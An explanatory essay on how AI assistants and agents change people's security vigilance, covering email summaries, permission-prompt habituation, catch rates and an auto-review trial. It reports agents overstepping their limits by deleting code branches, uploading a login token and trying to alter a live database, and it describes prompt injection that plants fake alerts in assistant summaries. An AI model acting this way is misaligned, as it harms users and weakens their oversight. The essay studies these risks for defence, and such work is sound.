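# AI assistants and human security vigilance: warnings, approvals, reassurance and friction

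## What changes when an assistant stands between a person and a risk?

Security vigilance is a person's readiness to notice and stop an action that would expose data, money or systems to harm. It covers everyday acts, such as checking who sent an email before opening the attachment, and rarer ones, such as refusing to let a program delete a database. Until recently, people did most of this checking themselves, with some help from spam filters and browser warnings. Many now make these decisions through an AI assistant, which may advise them, summarise their messages or ask their permission to act. Whether more dangerous actions get through depends partly on what the assistant catches and partly on what people stop checking themselves once they have it.

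### One email, read two ways

Suppose a woman opens a scammer's email about an unfinished tax return. The sender's name is "Tax Office", but the address beside it ends in a domain she has never seen. The message greets her as "Dear customer" and the grammar is slightly off. When she rests the mouse pointer on the link, her mail program shows a web address unrelated to the tax authority. Any one of these details could be enough to make her stop.

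Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*, use the term "security indicators" for the sender field, link destination and attachment file name that a mail program can show. The most telling part of a link is its registrable domain, which usually identifies who controls the site. Other warning signs lie in the message as a whole. Apple (2025) tells its customers to be wary of a message that looks very different from the company's earlier ones, asks for a password or card number, or arrives unrequested with an odd link.

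Now suppose an assistant manages the same woman's inbox. Her phone shows a one-line summary, marked as a priority: her tax return is incomplete and she owes 751 dollars. Below it, the assistant offers to fill in the form and pay. The summary leaves out the sender's address, the link is hidden behind the offer, and the assistant has rewritten the clumsy sentences. She cannot tell whether the message looks different from the tax authority's earlier letters, because every message in her summary looks the same. She is also now deciding whether she wants a chore done, whereas in the mail program she was deciding whether a message was genuine.

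AI features that summarise and sort email have already promoted scams. Crikey's *Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) describes an Australian iPhone user whose phone summarised a fake tax email and flagged it as a priority. Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI at La Trobe University, told Crikey that summaries can remove the signs of legitimacy, making genuine and fraudulent messages look alike. heise's *New AI sorting* reports a similar case of Apple Mail promoting an email that promised a refund. The email named no company, and its link led to an address that did not match the message. On an iPhone, the reader could see that address only by pressing and holding the link.

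When an assistant summarizes an email, the details it keeps can affect whether the reader recognizes phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender). The literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a study that links attention to an email's source and grammar with lower susceptibility to phishing, and attention to its subject line and urgency with higher susceptibility. A one-line summary tends to keep the subject and urgency and drop the source and grammar. The study found only a correlation, in a survey about a single phishing email, but it suggests that a summary could do more harm than you would expect from its brevity alone.

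Well before assistants began summarising emails, though, mail programs were hiding cues about the sender and attackers were faking them. As Veit and colleagues point out, a sender can write anything in the name field, including a false email address, and some mail programs show only that field by default. A scammer can also share a document through a genuine file-sharing service and put a malicious link in the invitation text, so that the email really does come from the service's address.

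### Adviser, reporter and actor

An assistant can stand between a person and a risk in three different roles, and they leave the person with different things to check.

As an adviser, the assistant answers a question such as "is this email safe?" The person already has at least some doubt and can usually still look at the original message. A wrong answer does harm only if the person acts on it.

As a reporter, the assistant tells the person what it has read or done, as in a digest of the morning's email or a note that it has finished a task. The person may have no doubts and has not asked about safety, so what the report leaves out matters most. Attackers can also manipulate reports through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content that an AI system reads, to divert it from the user's purpose. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*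 explains how this works in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. When a user asks for a summary, Copilot processes the whole body of the email, including any text the attacker put there. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the summary changes accordingly, and the user may read a fake security alert that appears to come from the assistant itself.

An assistant that uses tools to run commands, send email or buy things is usually called an agent. Before some of these actions, it shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one specific action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mistake that would have remained text in a chat can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer when the assistant can act. It also notes that the size of an action on the screen is a poor guide to its consequences. A single click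 can confirm something destructive, and one argument in a typed command can change what the whole command does. A person reading a permission prompt therefore has to judge effects that the prompt may barely indicate.

In real products the roles overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the product page for a personal agent, shows a morning brief for someone about to open a café. One item is a health permit that needs an approval and 640 dollars. The agent has already filled in the county's form, and a payment request follows with the amount, the words "County health permit", an eight-minute countdown and a choice between approving and "Not now". This is convenient, but the person approves a payment that the agent requests as actor largely on the basis of the summary it has just given as reporter. If the permit notice were forged, nothing in the payment request would obviously reveal it.

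### What agents can do in late 2026

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched personal agents in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse can send email, book travel, sell a car and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). It draws up its own plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). OpenAI's Dots each have their own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keep working after the user has closed the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Anthropic's Claude Duet is at an earlier stage and is available only as a preview with a waiting list, open to paying subscribers in the United States (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI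 agent. Here's what to know*).

Access to agents such as Dots is widening quickly. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and a new activity view lets users watch, stop or redirect what Dots are doing (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Most of them do not have an agent of this kind, but OpenAI can offer them one.

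These products keep the user involved at certain points. Keverenge reports that a Dot uses read-only tools for research it starts on its own, and that users can write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. Only the user can change a password. For purchases, Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele also reports that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time, so these checkpoints may not last.

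Programmers have worked with agents for longer and give them wider powers. OpenAI's Codex can operate any application on a Mac, run several agents at once and work on tasks for weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents from the company's internal log: an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store) after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Nobody had attacked these agents. They were pursuing the user's goal and went further than the user intended, so someone who watches only for signs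 of fraud would not be looking for this kind of mistake.

### Four claims about the erosion of vigilance

The worry that assistants erode vigilance combines four claims with different predictions. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the user sees fewer cues. In the second telling, the woman with the tax email is as careful as before, but she has less information to judge the email by. If this is the main problem, people who see a summary should catch fewer scams than people who see the original, and most of the gap should close when the assistant also shows the sender's address and the link's destination.

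Repetition may also dull attention. Habituation is the weakening of attention to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, and permission prompts that are nearly always harmless could plausibly cause it. Anthropic describes the effect among users of Claude Code as "approval fatigue". Researchers can test for it by placing the same dangerous request early in a session for some people and late for others. Complacency is related, but it means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked, and it can develop without repeated prompts. For example, someone who has received accurate summaries for months may stop opening the originals.

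Another mechanism is that trust in the assistant spreads to whatever it passes on. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, quotes Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso, who was struck by how much more convincing a planted message became when it appeared inside the assistant. That is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it could easily be tested by showing people the same false alert in an email and in the assistant's window and comparing how many act on it. Automation bias, which means following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, is closely related. It would be at work if the woman did open the original, saw the strange domain, and went ahead because the assistant had marked the message as a priority. Asking people whether they trust their assistant is not enough to test for these effects. *First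 Impressions* (2026), which looks at AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, distinguishes the trust people say they have in a summary from its influence on their choices, and the two can differ.

The last claim is that people's own skill declines. Someone who has not inspected a link for two years may no longer know what to look for. This claim is the hardest of the four to test because a study would have to run for a long time and include a comparison group without an assistant. Lost skill is also the only one of the four effects that should clearly persist after the assistant is switched off.

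These claims should be kept separate because they point to different remedies. Showing the sender's address helps when users lack cues, but does little for a user who has stopped reading. A tired user may benefit from fewer prompts, though this won't help someone who believes whatever the assistant relays.

### What an assistant might catch

An assistant could also make a person safer. It can read every message in full, compare the sender's domain with the domain of each link, and check the hundredth email of the day as carefully as the first, which few people do. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examines email agents instructed to look for a mismatch between sender and link, which reveals much ordinary phishing.

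According to the same work, an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link. An agent that relies on comparing the two may then cite the match as evidence that the email is legitimate. An assistant's errors may therefore cluster where attackers have worked out what it checks. In those cases, a person who knows that the tax authority never writes by email would do better than the assistant.

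### Catch rates, false alarms and base rates

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, here 1%. The catch rate is the share of those ten that a reviewer stops, whether the reviewer is a person or a program. A false alarm is a warning about or refusal of one of the 990 safe actions.

The table compares four reviewers, two of which are hypothetical extremes. The other two have the error rates that Anthropic published for the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which has a fast, cautious filter and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The 1% base rate is an assumption for the arithmetic.

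| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Safe actions stopped, of 990 | Share of stops that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 0 | 0 | no stops |
| Blocks everything | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | about 9 | about 84 | about 10% |
| Anthropic's filter and second stage together | about 8 | about 4 | about 68% |

The catch rate and the number of false alarms need to be judged together. A reviewer that blocks everything catches every dangerous action but makes the agent useless. One that allows everything raises no false alarms and is right 99% of the time, because 990 of the 1,000 actions were safe, but it catches nothing. The second stage gives up roughly one catch in ten to remove some 80 false alarms. That may be worthwhile, especially if a person would otherwise have to check each alarm, since the repetition of 84 needless interruptions could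 dull their attention to the nine that matter. It is less worthwhile if the extra missed action deletes a database. The catch figures are also rough, because Anthropic measured them on only 52 real dangerous actions.

The last column depends heavily on the base rate. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the two-stage reviewer is as accurate as before, but only about one in six of its stops is right. Someone who sees mostly mistaken stops may reasonably conclude that the warnings are of little use.

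The same arithmetic shows why an approval rate is a poor measure of vigilance. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which means they refuse about 70 of every 1,000. Those 70 could include all ten of the dangerous actions or none of them, so the users could be extremely vigilant or not vigilant at all. Telling the difference requires knowing which actions were dangerous, so experiments on approval plant dangerous requests among safe ones.

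People can become less vigilant and still be safer. Suppose a person working alone would stop six of ten dangerous actions. If an automatic reviewer stops eight and the person no longer checks at all, two more are caught than before. If the person had kept checking and caught one of the remaining two, the total would be nine. But the gain depends on the reviewer continuing to stop eight. If attackers learn what it misses, it will stop fewer, and the person who might have caught some of the others is no longer checking.

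## Why do people stop noticing repeated warnings?

Someone who clicks through a warning may no longer be taking it in, may be tired, or may have read it and concluded that it is probably wrong. The click looks the same in each case, although the remedies differ. A design change could win back lapsed attention, but it won't do much for someone who has learned that the warnings are usually mistaken.

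### How habituation works

The first time a program shows a box asking whether it may open a file, the user reads it and, without trying to, forms a memory of how it looks. When a similar box appears later, her brain automatically compares it with that memory. If the two match, she relies on the memory and looks at the box less closely. Each repetition strengthens the memory, so she looks less and less closely. If the box has changed and no longer matches, her attention returns. A break also helps, because the memory fades without repetition.

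This account goes back to a theory that Groves and Thompson published in 1970. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues apply it to computer security in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They hold that the comparison is unconscious, so a person can habituate to a warning while sincerely intending to take warnings seriously.

Fatigue should weaken people's response to new things as well as familiar ones. Researchers can test for this by showing people something unfamiliar late in a session. If people respond fully to it, fatigue does not explain their weak response to the familiar things.

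A reasoned decision to ignore warnings is harder to rule out, even by asking people why they ignored them. Vance and colleagues summarise a 2012 laboratory study in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% later said they had done so because they saw warnings every day. That answer could reflect habituation or a considered judgement that such warnings rarely matter. A better test is to change only the warning's appearance. Someone who has judged the warning by how often it was right has no reason to care about its colour, so if a new colour makes people heed it more, habituation was probably part of the problem.

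### What brain scans and eye movements add

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested for habituation using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow. The 25 participants each viewed 560 images, according to an Ars Technica article, *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015). Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further with more showings. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

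In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) reported a similar advantage for warnings that changed, among 80 people at their own computers. The researchers used mouse movement as a stand-in for attention.

In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, Böck (2015) objected that the first of these studies had few participants and that probably nobody had replicated it. He also doubted that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, a practice that makes it harder to publish only favourable results.

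Later scans address part of this objection. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each, mixed with 20 other screens that appeared only once. The brain's response to the repeated images kept falling up to the sixth showing, while the new screens still drew a stronger response almost everywhere the researchers looked. That makes general tiredness an unlikely explanation. Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screens in some regions, including one that other research links to anticipating bad events. But in those regions the response to both faded at about the same rate, so being alarming does not seem to protect a warning from habituation. The samples remain small, and much the same group of researchers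 ran all these studies, so a replication by outsiders would be more useful than another scan from the same laboratory.

A single scanner session also can't show what happens over a working week. For the 2018 paper, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day, the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied, each shown four times. The variations were simple: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

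People's gaze rested on an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and the scans showed no detectable recovery on the last day. People habituated more slowly to the warnings that varied, but their attention recovered no better between days.

Vance and colleagues point out that a person may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still do the safe thing, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a failure. To find out whether less attention leads to worse decisions, they needed to observe people making decisions in response to warnings.

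### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues set up an app store for Android phones and hid their connection with it. On each of 15 weekdays, students installed and ranked three apps from a choice of ten. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these four before starting, and the researchers warned students that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

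The analysis covers 102 students. Of these, 55 always saw the same permission list design, while the other 47 saw a design that changed each time, with 16 versions in all. Students saw fewer than five lists a day on average. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the group with the unchanging design refused 55% of them, while the group with the changing design refused 76%.

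In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with the unchanging design lowered the odds that a student would refuse a risky app by about 2.7%. The odds are the chance that she refuses the app divided by the chance that she installs it. The average student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, which would lower the refusal rate from 89%, where the model starts, to about 54%. With the changing design, each warning lowered the odds by only about 1.2%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although this estimate is imprecise.

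No student was harmed by installing a risky app, so some may have concluded that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. It could explain some or all of the 11-percentage-point fall among students who saw the changing design. It can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because both had the same harmless experience and differed only in how the lists looked. At the end, students still rated the risky permissions about 6 out of 7 for concern, against 2 for the safe ones. This suggests that most still believed in the danger, though it's easier to worry about a permission in a survey than to spot it in a list when you want to finish a task.

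The experiment is good evidence that changing a warning's appearance helps for three weeks. The researchers introduced a new set of designs every four days to keep the warnings novel, and it is unclear how long a product could keep doing this before people got used to the changes too.

### Habituation can spread to a warning nobody has seen before

Most interruptions on a phone or computer have nothing to do with security. People who habituate to these could pay little attention to a genuine warning, even the first time they see it. Psychologists call this carry-over generalisation.

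In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested for it with 600 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A different message replaced the notification after the first picture for half the participants, before they had seen any notifications, and after the fifteenth for the other half, when they had dismissed 14.

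Four versions of the message imitated real ones from the Firefox browser. Two of them, which asked for the user's location and for permission to install a browser extension, closely resembled the score notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small built-in programs), looked quite different. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the published odds.

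| Message | Resembled the notification? | Clicked through, no earlier notifications | Clicked through, after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes, closely | 25% | 46% |
| Install an extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The rise is fairly clear for the location request but less certain for the extension request, where it only just passes a lenient statistical test. Neither dissimilar message showed a reliable change.

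To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a yellow duck instead of a security message. People responded to the duck about as fast after 14 notifications as after none, so they were not simply tired or rushing through everything.

The messages also differed in content, however. The two that resembled the notification asked for a permission, while the other two concerned files, and people may have been warier of files from the start. A cleaner test would show the same request in two designs. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title, adds two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It reports that developers can reduce the carry-over by making security warnings look distinct or by making people respond to them differently.

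Years of using other software may have a similar effect. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed the voluntary nature of the choice made people less likely to consent, contrary to expectations from social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that compulsory licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one, and that a cue suggesting a real choice interrupts this habit.

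The experiment was very large and involved real users, but the researchers did not control how many licence agreements each person had already seen, so the claim that those agreements trained people is an inference. The behaviour they observed is perhaps closer to habit, in which a familiar cue triggers a practised action, than to habituation, in which a familiar cue gets less attention. A person facing a box with an "Allow" button may well be affected by both.

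### Rare threats are easier to miss

Even people who look carefully miss more threats when threats are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This is partly because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

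Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock looked for the same effect in email. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), participants did simulated clerical work involving sensitive personal information and handled 300 emails each. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group. A given attack was most likely to succeed in the 1% group, and accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the attack rate. This means that halving the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether it went from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

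Each participant in the 1% group saw only three attacks, compared with 60 in the 20% group, and so had less practice at recognising them. The effects of practice and expectation are hard to separate in an experiment like this. Outside the laboratory they occur together anyway, since people who rarely see attacks both expect few and get little practice.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as automation gets better at removing them. As with automatic review, though, people can become less vigilant and still be safer. Someone who catches 80% of 50 attacks lets ten through, but if a filter removes 40 of the 50, someone who catches only half of the rest lets five through. The paradox is more serious for attacks designed to evade the filter, because the filter removes the ordinary attacks that kept the person alert without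 making the evasive ones any rarer.

Varying a warning's appearance may bring back attention, but it doesn't make real threats more common, so the prevalence effect could still lead a person who reads every warning to miss one.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who reject security advice often act rationally. Following the advice requires daily effort from everyone, but it can at most prevent harm to the few who would otherwise become victims. He calculated that if users spent even one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. He also argued that virtually all certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity, were false alarms.

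Herley's reasoning also applies to a single warning. Reading it carefully is worthwhile when

*p* × *g* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *g* is how much careful reading raises the chance of stopping a dangerous action, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, careful reading would stop half of the dangerous ones, and each would cost 1,000 dollars. Reading is then worth five cents on average. If it takes ten seconds and the user values her time at 30 dollars an hour, it costs about eight cents. Ignoring the warning is the better choice, though not by much.

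The argument for ignoring warnings is weaker when losses vary widely. If the dangerous action would destroy a database worth 100,000 dollars, reading the same warning is worth five dollars, but a user can't tell how much is at stake without reading it. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as her employer or her customers, in which case ignoring the warning can be rational for her but bad overall. The chance of danger can also change, because attackers who learn that nobody reads a certain warning have more reason to do things that trigger it.

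Herley's explanation and habituation predict different behaviour. If users ignore warnings because reading them isn't worth the effort, as Herley argues, they should start reading again when they learn that the warnings have become more accurate or the stakes higher, but not when only the colour changes. In the app-store experiment, appearance alone made a considerable difference, so rational neglect can't fully explain that result. It may still explain much of why people ignore warnings that are almost always wrong.

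### Many browser users did heed their warnings

Even so, people often heed warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million real warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013), using data that the Chrome and Firefox browsers sent back to their makers. They found that Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users about a quarter.

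Results for certificate warnings were more mixed. Firefox users continued past 33% of them and Chrome users past 70.2%. Both browsers were warning of the same kind of problem, so the experience of the warning probably mattered. But the designs differed in several ways, and the data can't isolate the effect of any one of them. For example, Chrome required fewer clicks to continue, and Firefox by default remembered users' decisions to trust a site, so they saw fewer repeat warnings.

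The overall pattern fits Herley's argument better than the idea that people ignore all warnings. Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were seldom wrong, but they were more willing to continue past certificate warnings, which were often wrong. There is also slight evidence of habituation. As Kirwan and colleagues note, Akhawe and Felt found that people were least likely to heed the most common type of certificate error, and took this as a sign of warning fatigue. But warnings of that type may also have been wrong more often, in which case a reasoned decision to ignore them would produce the same result.

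Akhawe and Felt measured how often people continued past browser warnings. They did not measure how often continuing was a mistake or follow individuals as they saw more warnings. Their results are therefore compatible with the decline that Vance and colleagues observed. Both findings could be true if most people saw browser warnings too rarely to become deeply habituated to them.

### What this predicts for an agent's permission prompts

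Permission prompts from an AI agent look much more like the warnings people tune out than the ones they heeded. The prompts typically appear in the same place, with the same layout and buttons, whether the command would list files or delete them. The command itself varies, but this may not help much. The permissions in the app store varied too, and students still became worse at noticing the risky ones when the design around them stayed the same.

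Agents can also prompt users far more often. The students who always saw the same design viewed fewer than five lists a day, yet the share of risky apps they refused fell by more than a third. A programmer whose agent asks before every command could see that many prompts in a few minutes. Frequency itself seems to matter. In a 2014 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, showing people a message more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

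Most of an agent's requests are also safe. This encourages habituation, since repeated approval usually has no bad consequence. It also creates the conditions for the prevalence effect and gives users a reasonable excuse not to read the requests. All three would lower the catch rate, so researchers could not tell from a low catch rate alone which was responsible.

The effect may be smaller than in the older experiments. The user gave the agent its task and may be following its progress, so a request that doesn't fit the task could stand out more than an odd item in a list of app permissions. A bad approval can also have visible results, such as a missing file, and people habituate less easily to something that has recently hurt them.

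Comparing how often people catch dangerous requests placed early and late in a session would test part of this prediction. If habituation is the cause, people should also recover somewhat by the next morning, and they should catch more dangerous requests when the prompt has an unfamiliar design, even if the wording is identical. If people have instead reasonably judged that the agent is nearly always right, they should catch about as many with the new design, but many more after being told that the agent recently made a serious mistake.

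## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on whether an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, could replace permission prompts in Claude Code. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests, and most approved it.

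### The trial

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

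The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
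| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 143 commands and auto mode stopped 937, including 137 that both stopped. The testers refused six that auto mode let through, and auto mode stopped 800 that the testers let through. Neither stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten of all the commands.

Human review added very little to automatic review. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

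The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Even with their low overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16 if their chance of noticing a command had nothing to do with whether auto mode noticed it. People and software seem to have missed some of the same commands, which limits the value of a person as a backstop. The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, a single command that fooled nearly everybody could account for the pattern.

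Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed about the same throughout.

Habituation predicts this decline, but the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Even when the dangerous command came early, only 17% of testers stopped it. If that rate had held, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have gone through. Some testers may already have been habituated by similar tools at work, and others may never have thought they were supposed to judge the prompts.

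### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects, so the loss from a bad approval, Herley's *L*, was close to zero and careful reading was hardly worth their time. Someone who believes that a test environment is disposable might even approve a command they know will delete everything in it. A developer with years of work on the same machine would probably catch more. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, but that seems unlikely to have outweighed the low stakes.

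It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) describes in full in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If many rarely used a command line, some of the misses reflect a lack of knowledge rather than inattention.

The comparison between early and late prompts has a different weakness. Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned how many prompts a tester would see before the dangerous one. If the dangerous command instead appeared after a set time, a tester who approved each prompt in two seconds would see far more prompts before it than one who read each for 20 seconds. The group with 50 or more prompts would then contain mostly hasty people, and the catch rate would fall with the number of prompts even if no individual became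 less attentive.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids this problem by following the same people over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either.

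Nobody knows how many of those approvals were mistakes, because the review data track individuals over time but include no right answer to compare their decisions with. Some reviewers may have correctly learned which agents and tasks they could trust. Anthropic's trial has a known right answer, but it tests each person only once. Together, the two sources make a real decline in scrutiny fairly likely, though its size is uncertain.

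The trial did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Auto mode probably did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, because in Anthropic's March tests it blocked only 0.4% of safe actions by the company's own employees' agents. But Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then. The trial must also have produced thousands of ordinary prompts, which it could have used to measure false alarms by both the testers and auto mode.

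Anthropic also gives no examples of the dangerous commands. If they resembled the cases its engineers had written blocking rules for, the test favoured auto mode.

The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, and it promotes the mode as a way to leave agents working for hours. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's claims about prompt injection.

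These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of what a developer catches at work. They are less likely to overturn the finding that auto mode catches more than people do, because people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match it. But that finding may not hold for unusually careful people. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

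### A 97% approval rate is not proof of inattention

Alongside the trial, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because a perfectly vigilant user would also approve 99% of prompts if 1% were dangerous.

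The share of prompts that a user refuses is

*r* = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *f*,

where *d* is the base rate of dangerous prompts, *h* is the user's catch rate and *f* is the share of safe prompts that she refuses. With *r* at 3% and *d* at 1%, a user who catches nothing must be refusing 3.0% of safe prompts, and one who catches everything must be refusing 2.0%. The refusal rate therefore gives a fairly good idea of her false alarms but almost no information about her catch rate.

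The share of agent actions that are dangerous is unknown but probably low. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. This is only a rough guide to danger, because irreversible actions such as emailing a customer are usually harmless, and reversible ones can still leak a secret.

OpenAI's figures are closer to what a user would see. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted workspace where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 (99%) and denied seven. If those decisions were roughly right, an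 attentive person should also approve about 99% of such requests.

By this standard, Claude Code's users refuse more often than danger alone would justify. People also refuse for other reasons, such as when the agent is about to edit the wrong file or when they have changed their minds.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, which could have happened because people paid less attention, because better models made fewer objectionable requests, because the mix of users and prompts changed, or through some combination of these.

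Testers in the trial refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while users refuse about 3% of all prompts, nearly all of which are presumably safe. People do seem to react to danger, but not strongly. After 50 or more prompts, the testers' catch rate was about 5%, barely above the users' overall refusal rate. At that point, a refusal would be weak evidence that the command was dangerous. The comparison is loose because the testers and the users are different people doing different work.

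Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual approval prompts, so they don't approve everything the tool shows them. This doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step in a plan, because there are many more reasons to reject a plan than a prompt. A safe plan can still be too complicated, miss a requirement or differ from what the user had in mind. People may well read plans more carefully, since plans are rarer and easier to understand, but a 13-fold difference in rejections doesn't mean a 13-fold difference in attention.

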